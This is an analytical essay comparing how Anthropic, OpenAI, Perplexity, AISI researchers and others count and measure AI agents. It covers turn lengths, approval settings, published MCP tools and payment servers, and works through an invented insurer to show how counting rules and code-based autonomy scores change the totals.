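Claude's turns can get shorter even when the user gives it the same freedom. For example, if Anthropic trains Claude to ask more questions, its turns get shorter because each question ends a turn. Harder tasks tend to make turns longer.

New users can also change the figure. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as existing users but no very long ones, the share of turns above any high threshold would halve, even if existing users behaved the same as before. Anthropic suggests that the larger user base may partly explain the decline after mid-January.

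Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, and a model might finish such a task in 20 minutes. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, so the gap between them is weak evidence for its argument.

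In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees of an AI company are unusual users, so these results may not apply to others.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a rough outside check, using a separate set of Claude Code records. It found a median session length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. A session can contain several turns, so these times should be longer than Anthropic's turn lengths. Both datasets show mostly short work and a few very long runs.

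### Approvals and interruptions

When manual approval was still Claude Code's default, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks new users interrupt less because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means that a count of "unsupervised agents" based on the automatic approval setting would include many that someone is watching.

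The comparison doesn't prove that people use automatic approval more as they gain experience. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show whether their habits changed.

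The approval figures are also hard to update because automated review is now the default on several plans, so a session without manual approval no longer means that the user chose to give Claude more freedom.

### Anthropic's later measure: who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

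This measure is better than turn length in one respect, because a faster model doesn't change who made a decision. But it relies on a model to classify which decisions are meaningful.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four turns, or roughly 40 actions, which is close to the 38 tool calls in the curators' workshop. Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and about 12 for experts, so the same product acted more independently for experts.

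The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person sends prompts. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority. Excluding non-interactive sessions makes agents look more closely supervised than they are, because a person is least likely to be present in them.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) has newer monthly data on the API, chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It covers how AI use spreads through the economy rather than how closely people supervise agents.

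### What OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft measured

OpenAI's closest equivalent is a study of Codex, its agent for coding and other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes systems as agentic to the extent that they can act on a user's behalf, but for its counts it treats Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational.

They also report that in the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Under Anthropic's definition, more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns would count as agent activity, while about 40% of Codex turns would be left out because they used no external tool.

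The choice of rule could reverse which product has more agent activity:

- Turns needed on ChatGPT for each Codex turn: 60.3 ÷ 21.9 ≈ 2.8

ChatGPT had more turns that used tools than Codex did if people took more than about 2.8 times as many turns with ChatGPT. That seems very likely, because fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, since a simple chat may involve a tool and some agentic work needs few tools.

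OpenAI's headline count is the number of people using Codex, which *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts at more than 5 million weekly active users. Many of them run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues' figures imply that, of every 100 users outside OpenAI, roughly 65 never ran more than one agent at a time during the week, about 25 peaked at two and about ten peaked at three or more.

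- Agents per 100 users, each at their own busiest moment: 65 + (25 × 2) + (10 × 3) = 145
- For 5 million users: 5 million × 1.45 ≈ 7.3 million

The same week of use therefore counts as 5 million users or at least about 7 million agents. The number of agents running at any one moment is lower than the weekly total, because users are busy at different times.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has published two studies of its own agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) used data from the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to study general-purpose agents that work on the open web. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared Search with Computer, which carries out tasks from end to end.

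Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) is less comparable because it covers conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, not the agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools.

| Study | What it treats as an agent | Main unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Any AI system with tools for taking actions | Tool call | Nearly 50% of calls are for software engineering |
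| Johnston and colleagues | Codex | User, turn or amount of output | Software work is the largest use |
| Yang and colleagues, Comet | An assistant that acts in a web browser | Query | 55% of queries are for personal use |
| Yang and colleagues, Computer | A product that completes whole tasks | Session | 26 minutes of autonomous work per session |

Anthropic, OpenAI and a study of OpenRouter all found that software is the leading use. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the OpenRouter study found that programming accounted for 58% of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. All three results are somewhat biased towards software, because OpenAI's Codex began as a coding tool and long coding jobs use many calls and tokens.

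People used Perplexity's browser agent for a different mix of tasks. Productivity and learning were the two largest topics, together accounting for 57% of queries, and only 30% of queries were for professional use. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because people are unlikely to choose a browser assistant for writing software, and a query counts once however many steps the agent takes to answer it.

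Each study also found that heavy use is concentrated among a few people. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total, but those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, the totals were much lower. Claude Code's turn lengths can't show when people run agents in parallel, because ten agents that each work for five minutes produce ten short turns.

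Perplexity's 26 minutes is hard to compare with Claude Code's median of 45 seconds per turn, because it covers a whole session and comes from tasks that people had tried with both Computer and Search. On the same tasks, Search did 33 seconds of autonomous work per session, which is not much less than a typical Claude Code turn, even though Perplexity classes Search as a conversational assistant.

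## Counting published agent tools

Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity could study agents at work because those agents ran on the companies' own systems. Outsiders don't have the companies' usage records, but they can see many of the tools that developers publish for agents. Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, counted 177,436 of these tools for *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026).

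The tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the online shop built an MCP server for its order system, the server might offer one tool to look up an order, one to calculate the refund and one to send the money. Any agent that supports MCP could then use all three.

### Why count tools instead of agents

Stein describes an agent by three properties. Its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, its goal complexity depends on its underlying model and memory, and its action space (the range of actions it can take) depends on its tools.

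Published tools are evidence only of an agent's action space, but the action space most directly limits the damage an agent can do. The model may make mistakes or be manipulated, but it needs a tool to delete a database or lose a payment.

This argument works best for narrow tools. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of ChatGPT reaching a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login or a code tool with the right access keys. Without the login, the browser tool could not open the Drive. The action space of general tools like the browser and code tools therefore also depends on credentials, which a list of published tools doesn't include.

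### Where the tools and download figures came from

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from two popular lists. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and kept servers that clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 servers, with about nine tools each.

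The data run from November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, to February 2026. In the last year of that period, the total rose from about 4,888 tools to 177,000. But Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for newer ones, and dated them all to the server's creation. A server that opened in December 2024 with two tools and had twenty by October 2025 would add twenty to the December 2024 total. This makes growth look slower than it was, although leaving out projects that developers had deleted before the search would make it look faster.

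To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install software packages. Only 3,854 servers, about 20% of the total, had download figures. These servers offered 42,498 tools.

### Perception, reasoning and action

Claude sorted each tool by its direct impact, using a taxonomy from CAISI, the US centre that asked for evidence on agent security:

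- Perception tools access and read data, for example by searching the internet or querying a database.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. They include calculators, simulations and planning aids.
- Action tools modify something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending emails or steering a drone.

Claude also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, if it gives access to a constrained environment such as one company's service, or general-purpose, if it gives access to an open one such as the web. Every tool on a server has the same label. *How are AI agents used?* classifies these three tools as follows:

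| Tool | Direct impact | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Perception | Narrow |
| Check any website for accessibility problems | Reasoning | General |
| Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Action | Narrow |

The accessibility checker is a borderline case because it has to read a website before it can analyse it. The action class is broader than write access because it includes tools for logging in and clicking through websites. If the shop's agent logged in to a supplier's site to check a price, it would use action tools without changing anything important.

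To judge how much was at stake, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Claude matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in three steps, choosing among 12 broad fields, then about 33 groups and finally about 47 tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O*NET has asked workers what effect their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treated occupations scoring above 75 on a 0-to-100 scale as high-stakes and those scoring from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes.

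These scores describe jobs, so they can be too high or too low for individual tools. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically supported the less serious tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. But a tool that can delete a company's live database would probably count as only medium-stakes, because systems administration is a medium-stakes occupation.

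### How reliable the labels are

Stein recruited 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning to label samples of 100 tools or 100 servers without seeing Claude's answers. The last column below shows the agreement expected from giving every item Claude's most common label, assuming the samples resemble the full dataset.

| Label | People's agreement with Claude | Agreement from always giving the commonest label |
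|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of a tool | 81% | 51% |
| Task domain of a server | 78% | 68% |
| Generality of a server | 72% | 79% |

People and Claude agreed on direct impact far more often than this simple strategy would, so the three classes seem fairly dependable. The generality label seems much less dependable, since someone answering "narrow" every time would probably have matched Claude more often than the experts did. Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for direct impact but only about 0.3 for the other two labels.

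The download results depend on very few of these labels. Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of NPM downloads, and another 13 accounted for 43% of PyPI downloads. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling one of them could noticeably change the totals, but a reader could check all 26 by hand in an afternoon.

### What people publish and what they install

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools, and servers mainly for that work accounted for 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools but 5% of downloads.

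Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though AISI's web summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting share as 24%. Use of perception tools did not fall in absolute terms, because total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million.

The early rise came from tools for particular software packages, and most of the later rise came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads but stayed at about 21% of published servers. Action tools were only 36% of published tools. The shift was therefore mostly in what people chose to install, and a count of published tools alone would have missed much of it.

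The 65% also depends on an assumption about how people use servers. Download figures cover whole servers, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose people install a document reader with three perception tools 100 times and a browser controller with 30 tools, 20 of them for actions, ten times:

- Document reader: 100 × 3 = 300 uses, none of them actions
- Browser controller: 10 × 30 = 300 uses, 200 of them actions
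- Action tools' share of use: 200 ÷ 600 ≈ 33%

Only 9% of the installations in this example included any action tools. Someone who installed the browser controller just to read web pages would still add 20 uses of action tools. The direction of the trend is plausible given how popular browser control became, but the exact percentages partly reflect how many tools each server offers.

### Payments, and the trial with UK authorities

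The work included a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, and AISI is collaborating with the Bank of England. One concern for regulators is that agents could make large numbers of cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and receive less oversight than bank transfers.

Claude rated each server's payment functions from 0 to 4. Level 1 servers can only show information such as past payments, and level 2 servers can create a payment request. Level 3 servers can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and level 4 servers can pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

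Stein reports that servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments. However, a note on the chart of this growth describes the servers as having "any tools for payments", so the total may include some that only display invoices. The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold while the number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold, so payments seem to have grown about as fast as MCP overall.

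The study calls these ratings payment "autonomy" levels, although it argues that autonomy depends on configuration. The ratings measure only what a server permits, so an agent with a level 4 server might send cryptocurrency unattended or might need a person to approve every transfer.

An earlier version of this work appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It classified more than 1,000 finance-focused servers and found that new ones increasingly allowed agents to execute transactions, with the sharpest increase from June to July 2025. AISI warned that it had not verified the publishers' claims about what their servers could do.

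When Stein compared the number of action tools for each occupation with its stakes, high-stakes financial jobs also stood out, with more tools than the overall pattern predicted. But that pattern explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many jobs would fall far from it. The count of payment servers is better evidence that developers are building tools for moving money.

### What a download measures

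A download records an installation, which may lead to thousands of tool calls or none. If the shop starts its coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every night and installs a server each time, that one agent adds about 30 downloads a month. If its refund agent connects to a payment company's remote server, that agent adds no downloads, however many refunds it sends. Download counts also omit ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat app.

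Stein accepts that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study checked them against Smithery's own usage counts, which include remotely hosted servers. IT tools made up about 80% of use on Smithery and 90% of NPM and PyPI downloads. Both shares are well above the nearly 50% of tool calls that Anthropic observed for software engineering, though the categories and agents covered differ.

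"MCP downloads" can also mean downloads of software development kits (SDKs), which contain ready-made code for using the protocol. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of more than 97 million SDK downloads a month, about seven times Stein's 14 million. Developers use SDKs to build both servers and the applications that connect to them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 81% of 1,723 such applications on GitHub used an official SDK to communicate with servers.

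### Agents and tools that the count misses

None of these totals can be converted into a number of agents, because one agent can use fifty tools, thousands of agents can share a single tool, and many published tools may have no users.

This method does not count private tools. The shop's invoice workflow, for example, would not appear among the payment servers because it pays suppliers through the shop's own software. Stein therefore describes the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

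Agents can also act without MCP. A coding agent with access to a command line can edit files, install software and contact other services by typing commands. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents on computer tasks with and without MCP tools. The tools improved accuracy for most models, but agents could complete some of the tasks using only the screen.

Downloads of general-purpose tools are also hard to interpret, because a download of a browser tool doesn't show whether an agent will test a website, buy shoes or file a tax return. Downloads reveal less about what agents do as people rely more on such tools. Stein proposes also monitoring "skills", which are published instructions for particular workflows. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 76% of skills document the use of tools or scripts, so skills could help show what agents do with a browser or command line.

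The method would stop working if agents built their own tools whenever they needed them. Developers already use agents to build many public tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein says this misses assistance that left no label. Easy tool-building could raise the public count without any increase in demand, or lower it if agents did not publish the tools they built.

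### The case for an early signal

Stein replies that public tools are useful mainly because they appear early. A developer with no connection to Google published a Google Calendar server on GitHub on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude's chat app (April 2025) and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT (August 2025).

The example shows that public tools can appear before their counterparts in major products, but Stein chose it with hindsight. A regulator would also need to know how many servers never had such a counterpart, since thousands of false alarms would make the warning useless. A study could take every server published in a given month and check a year later how many had counterparts in major products. For now, Stein's more modest recommendation seems right, which is to use tool counts to decide where to look and then rely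 on interviews and usage data for detail.

### Larger counts since March 2026

The count is already dated, and AISI's blog listed no newer edition in November 2026. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 and found that almost half of the MCP-related projects in their dataset had appeared since the start of the year. The number of new projects peaked in March, after the period Stein's data cover. It then fell, but possibly only because the newest projects had not yet had time to pass the filter.

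The quality threshold strongly affects the total. Chidambaram and colleagues began with 148,919 distinct projects. They removed empty and inactive ones, then kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes, which left 33,319. Requiring all three conditions would have left 3,703. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) is stricter and checks the code itself for evidence that a project implements MCP.

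The largest count of tools comes from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected servers from 17 marketplaces and extracted tools from the source code instead of relying on descriptions. They found 1,328,233 tools, about 7.5 times as many as Stein:

- Servers with code they could analyse: 110,482 ÷ 19,388 ≈ 5.7 times as many
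- Tools per server: 12.0 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 1.3 times as many

Most of the difference therefore comes from the number of servers. Tang and colleagues searched later, covered more marketplaces and included projects with no stars.

Many of these tools do the same thing. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail. They grouped 953,172 of the tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities, about 16 tools each. The grouping is imperfect, since only 85% of the pairs they checked within a group were functionally comparable. But a count of capabilities is closer to what Stein wanted to measure, because another tool for sending Gmail messages adds little to what agents can do.

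Tang and colleagues report that 85% of tools serve domains other than software development, while Stein puts 67% of tools in IT. Much of this gap probably comes from the categories. Tang and colleagues treat software development as one of 18 domains, separate from infrastructure, data, the web and AI, whereas Stein's IT category covers designing, building and maintaining IT systems of every kind. A tool that queries a database could easily count as IT in Stein's study and data in Tang's. Software development and infrastructure together make up 26% of Tang's dataset, so the rest of the gap must come from the other technical domains, the different mix of servers or disagreements over individual tools.

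## One company counted under each rule

Published counts cover different companies at different dates, so it is hard to tell how much they differ because of their rules. Applying each rule to one company over the same period removes the differences in company and date.

Northmoor is an invented insurer with 3,000 employees. Over 28 days, it has these systems:

- 400 assistants that employees built with Microsoft's low-code tools. Employees used 150 of them during the period. Of those 150, 50 can change records once the user approves, and all the other assistants only read.
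- One website chatbot from another supplier, which follows a script.
- One coding agent, also from another supplier, which 200 developers use. 60 of them have turned on full automatic approval, and the other 140 approve each action.
- Five workflows that Northmoor's engineers wrote in their own code. Each starts when something happens, such as a customer submitting a new address. A language model then updates the records through tools, with nobody watching.

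The chatbot, the coding agent and all five workflows were active during the period.

One measure of activity is the number of write calls, which are tool calls that change something. Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 write calls per developer, each of the 50 assistants that change records makes 20, and each workflow makes 2,000.

| What is counted | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least one agent | Northmoor itself | 1 |
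| Configured systems | 400 + 1 + 1 + 5 | 407 |
| Systems active in the 28 days | 150 + 1 + 1 + 5 | 157 |
| Active systems with write access | 50 + 1 + 5 | 56 |
| The same, with the coding agent counted once per user | 50 + 200 + 5 | 255 |
| Agents acting without a person approving each action, per user | 60 + 5 | 65 |
| Agents started by events, with no human involved | 5 | 5 |
| Write calls | 200,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 | 211,000 |

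The coding agent makes about 95% of the write calls.

### How the published rules would treat Northmoor

McKinsey's survey would record one respondent whose organisation uses agents, and the Census Bureau would count Northmoor as one firm that uses AI. An employment-weighted version of the Census figure would count it as 3,000 workers.

If Northmoor were in the Fortune 500, it would also count toward Microsoft's published share of large firms with active agents, even if its employees had used only one of the 400 assistants. If Microsoft counted agents instead of companies under the same rule, it would find 150, because the coding agent, the chatbot and the workflows don't run on the two tools it measures.

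Microsoft's Agent 365 register would show Northmoor's administrators two other numbers. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 overview*, the first is the total of all agents available in the company's catalogue, including ready-made ones from Microsoft and its partners. If Northmoor registered everything it runs, that total would be at least 407. The second is the number of people who interacted with at least one agent in the last 30 days. The five workflows would count toward only the first number, because nobody interacts with them.

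The regulators' descriptions give different totals. NIST's request for evidence on agents that make persistent changes would cover roughly the 56 active systems with write access. The EU's definition of an AI system would probably cover 406 of the 407, leaving out only the scripted chatbot.

The AI Agent Index would not list anything Northmoor built, because Staufer and colleagues include only public products. The coding agent might be listed as its developer's product, whether or not Northmoor used it. A register like Moltbook's could list any number of Northmoor accounts, since Wiz found no limit on sign-ups.

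A dataset of published tools would include nothing from Northmoor unless its engineers put their tools online. If Northmoor's systems all ran on Claude, Anthropic would record more than 211,000 tool calls, because it also counts calls that only read. It would not know that the calls came from 56 systems or 255 agents.

### Six causes of high and low counts

The totals differ for six reasons: the threshold, the unit, the window, the coverage, the weighting and the respondent.

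The threshold is what a system must be able to do to qualify. Requiring write access cuts Northmoor's count of active systems from 157 to 56. Surveys of AI use show a similar effect. Allen reports that, in the Atlanta Fed's survey, 78% of workers worked for employers that used some kind of AI, but only 54% worked for employers that used large language models. The same executives answered both questions, and their answers were weighted the same way.

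The total is 56 if the coding agent counts as one system and 255 if it counts as 200 agents, one per user. The same choice would make a much larger difference at Microsoft, where Cowork, one agent in the company's register, had 58,000 active users among staff, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft puts Agent 365 to work* (2026). The total of 255 still mixes two units, because it counts the coding agent once per user but each assistant only once. If 40 people shared one of the record-changing assistants, counting everything per user would add another 39.

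A 28-day window removes the 250 assistants that nobody used. The effect can be large at a company where anyone can build an agent. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents inside the company, which together gave employees more than 65,000 responses a day over 28 days:

- Responses in 28 days: 65,000 × 28 = 1.82 million
- Responses per agent: 1.82 million ÷ 500,000 ≈ 3.6

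Popular agents probably gave far more responses each than the others, many of which may have given none. The figure for responses may also leave out agents that work without answering anyone. Redmond Channel Partner adds that the register helps administrators find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents, so the register's total could include all three.

Coverage is the set of products, companies or places that the data include. Microsoft's two tools cover 150 of Northmoor's 157 active systems (96%), but less than 1% of the changes that the 157 systems make. The seven missing systems include the coding agent and the workflows, which make 210,000 of the 211,000 write calls.

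The coding agent's share depends on what is counted. It makes up 2% of Northmoor's active systems with write access, 78% of the agents if agents are counted per user, and 95% of the write calls. Shares of published tools also vary with the measure. In *How are AI agents used?*, "official" servers from registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub offer about 5% of the tools but account for about 58% of server downloads. Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. In the same paper's comparison of earlier studies, computing and mathematical work accounts for 30% of queries to Perplexity's Comet agent and 29% of its users.

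The count can depend on the respondent, the person who supplies the information. An executive at Northmoor who knew only about projects with a budget might report seven systems: the chatbot, the coding agent and the workflows. An employee might report only the assistant she built. Allen cites early workplace surveys in which employees used generative AI without management's knowledge or approval, but he doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of individuals.

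These causes can combine. Microsoft's rule would give Northmoor 150 agents because of its low threshold, its 28-day window and its limited coverage. Correcting the coverage would raise the total to 157, but if the rule also required write access, the total would fall to 56. A published number with one known upward bias is therefore not necessarily too high.

### Leaving out the coding agent

Some counts leave out coding agents or report them separately. Staufer and colleagues exclude products that can only write code, and McKinsey lists software coding agents apart from other agents in one of its questions. Both choices are reasonable, but at Northmoor they would have opposite effects on two measures of supervision:

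| Measure | With the coding agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents with write access, per user | 255 | 55 |
| Share acting without a person approving each action | 25% | 9% |
| Write calls | 211,000 | 11,000 |
| Share made without a person approving each action | 33% | 91% |

The share of agents acting without approval falls because the exclusion removes all 200 developers, including the 60 on automatic approval. That leaves 50 supervised assistants and five unattended workflows. But the assistants make few calls, so the workflows account for 10,000 of the remaining 11,000.

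Using the same facts about Northmoor, someone could exclude coding and then choose the count that supports the conclusion they want. Counting agents would show that people closely supervise agents, and counting calls would show the reverse.

### Growth without new agents

Suppose that Northmoor publishes the number of active agents with write access every year. In the first year it counts the coding agent once, and in the second it counts it once per user, but nothing else changes:

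- First year: 56
- Second year: 255
- Apparent growth: (255 − 56) ÷ 56 ≈ 355%

Reversing the order of the two rules would produce an apparent fall of 78%. Real figures have both risen and fallen after such changes. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use rose when it broadened its question, and the AI Agent Index shrank when its researchers tightened the criteria.

A change of definition is easier to miss when a chart connects the results. McKinsey plots the share of organisations using AI since 2017 as one line, and a footnote lists the four definitions used over that time. From 2020, an organisation counted if it had adopted AI in at least one function. Since 2025, it has had to use AI regularly in at least one. The share rose from 78% in the last survey with the old definition to 88% in the first with the new one. Regular use sounds like a stricter test, so the change may have made the rise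 look smaller, not larger.

A company's count can jump even under a fixed rule if a supplier changes a product's settings, as Anthropic did when it made automated review the default on several Claude Code plans. If Northmoor's coding agent were Claude Code on one of those plans, its count of agents acting without a person approving each action could rise from 65 to as many as 205 without any developer asking for more automation. Unlike the increase caused by the change of unit, this one would reflect a real change, because people would be approving fewer actions. On the Enterprise plan, where the new mode remained optional, the count could have stayed at 65.

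A publisher that has to change its rule can keep its series usable by counting one period under both the old and new rules. If Northmoor published both 56 and 255 for the second year, readers could see that there had been no growth.

### What a published count must state

Two counts are comparable only if readers can tell whether they used the same rule. A publisher therefore has to state:

- The tests for an agent, with any minimums. These should make clear whether reading counts as acting, whether scripted systems qualify and whether coding agents are included.
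- The unit, including whether a shared system counts once or once per user and how the count treats duplicates and copies.
- The start and end dates of the activity window, and what an agent had to do in that time to count as active.
- The products, companies and countries that the data cover, with any large known gaps.
- Who supplied the information, and whether it came from memory, public documents or automatic records.
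- For a share or an average, the denominator, the weights and the number of responses or records.
- Any change in the rule or in important default settings since the previous count, preferably with one period counted both ways.

Small errors in these details can change what a number means. Staufer and colleagues say McKinsey's 2025 survey covered 1,993 companies, but McKinsey reported 1,993 participants, and two of them could have worked for the same company.

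A complete statement can be short. Northmoor could report that it had 56 active AI agents between 1 and 28 June, counting each configured system once, so a coding agent with 200 users counts as one. It would also say that an agent had to use a language model, have permission to change files or records, and have run at least once in those 28 days. Finally, it would say that the figure came from its own logs, covered all the software it runs, and used the same rule as the year before.

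## Which properties should anchor counts used in risk assessment

Readers could use Northmoor's statement that it had 56 active agents in June to compare the company with others, but not to judge how much harm its agents could do. The 56 include assistants that wait for an employee's approval before changing a record, and workflows that change thousands of records with nobody watching. A count used in risk assessment has to count these two kinds of system separately.

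Autonomy, tool access and goal persistence are the most useful properties for anchoring counts used in risk assessment. An agent's autonomy affects whether anyone can catch a mistake in time, its tool access limits how much damage the mistake can do, and its persistence affects how long the mistake can continue. Goal complexity matters too, but it depends largely on the underlying model, so it is less useful for distinguishing between agents that run on the same model.

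### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

The simplest measure of autonomy is whether a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. The company that runs the agent can check this in the agent's settings. This measure can understate autonomy, because some people approve everything without reading it, and it can overstate autonomy, because some Claude Code users who turn on automatic approval still watch and interrupt.

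Outsiders rarely see those settings. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose inspecting an agent's orchestration code instead, which is the software that passes a model's outputs to tools or other agents and returns the results. Inspecting the code doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheap and the agent can't do any damage.

The method was designed for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems in which several agents can exchange messages. An inspector scores each of five attributes at one of three levels. The first two attributes concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

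| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on exchanges | No limit |
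| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most of these scores depend on particular lines of code. For human involvement, the inspector looks for a setting whose value is "always", "terminate" or "never". For orchestration, a limit of one exchange gives the lower score, a larger limit gives the middle score and no limit gives the higher one. An agent gets the higher score for actions unless its code explicitly turns off the ability to run code. For observability, the inspector searches for code that keeps logs or shows the user what is happening, because there is no single setting to check.

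If Northmoor's engineers had built their workflows with AutoGen, a workflow might get a low autonomy score for orchestration because its steps are fixed, a middling score for actions, and a high score for human involvement because it runs without consulting anyone. Averaging these scores would make the workflow look moderately autonomous and hide the fact that nobody oversees it. Cihon and colleagues sensibly report the attributes separately.

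Three researchers tested the method on ten AutoGen applications. Eight could run any code, seven never consulted the user and three had no limit on exchanges. All ten kept logs or gave users some view of what was happening. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, although one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container. Defaults therefore deserve attention, because changing them in a popular framework could affect many agents.

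The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, with the highest agreement on orchestration (0.67) and the lowest on actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions is a concern because an agent's possible actions matter so much for risk. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the code harder to judge.

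But kappa also tends to be low when most items get the same score. If each researcher's scores had the same distribution as the final ones, the raw agreement would have been similar for both attributes:

- Actions: chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so a kappa of 0.30 means 0.68 + (0.30 × 0.32) ≈ 78% agreement
- Orchestration: chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 38%, so a kappa of 0.67 means 0.38 + (0.67 × 0.62) ≈ 80% agreement

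Ten applications are too few to show whether inspectors can tell the levels apart, especially when eight of them have the same score for actions. A better test would include more agents with limited tools.

A setting can also restrict a system less than it appears to. An AutoGen agent that "always" consults its user may continue after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply. The container in the middle level for environment protects the host computer, but by default the agent inside can still reach the internet. One agent may consult the user while others in the same system work without any human input. The paper describes this arrangement in two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG. Its written rule puts mixed settings in the middle, but its final scores put Dream Team at the higher level of autonomy for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lower one.

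Code inspection also misses choices that users make later. Northmoor's coding agent has the same code for all 200 developers, but 60 of them have turned on automatic approval. A regulator would need access to inspect a proprietary agent's code, and every framework would need its own list of settings to check. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to score all open-source AutoGen applications and comparing some of the results with tests of running agents. For now, code inspection is better suited to finding agents that could run unattended than to counting those that do.

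### What an agent's tools allow

A useful measure of tool access is the most damaging action an agent could take with its current tools and credentials. The company that runs the agent can list those tools and credentials. A bank or database provider can see what the agent's account is allowed to do on its own service, but not what the agent can do elsewhere. Outsiders mostly see published tools, which *How are AI agents used?* sorts by whether they read, analyse or change things.

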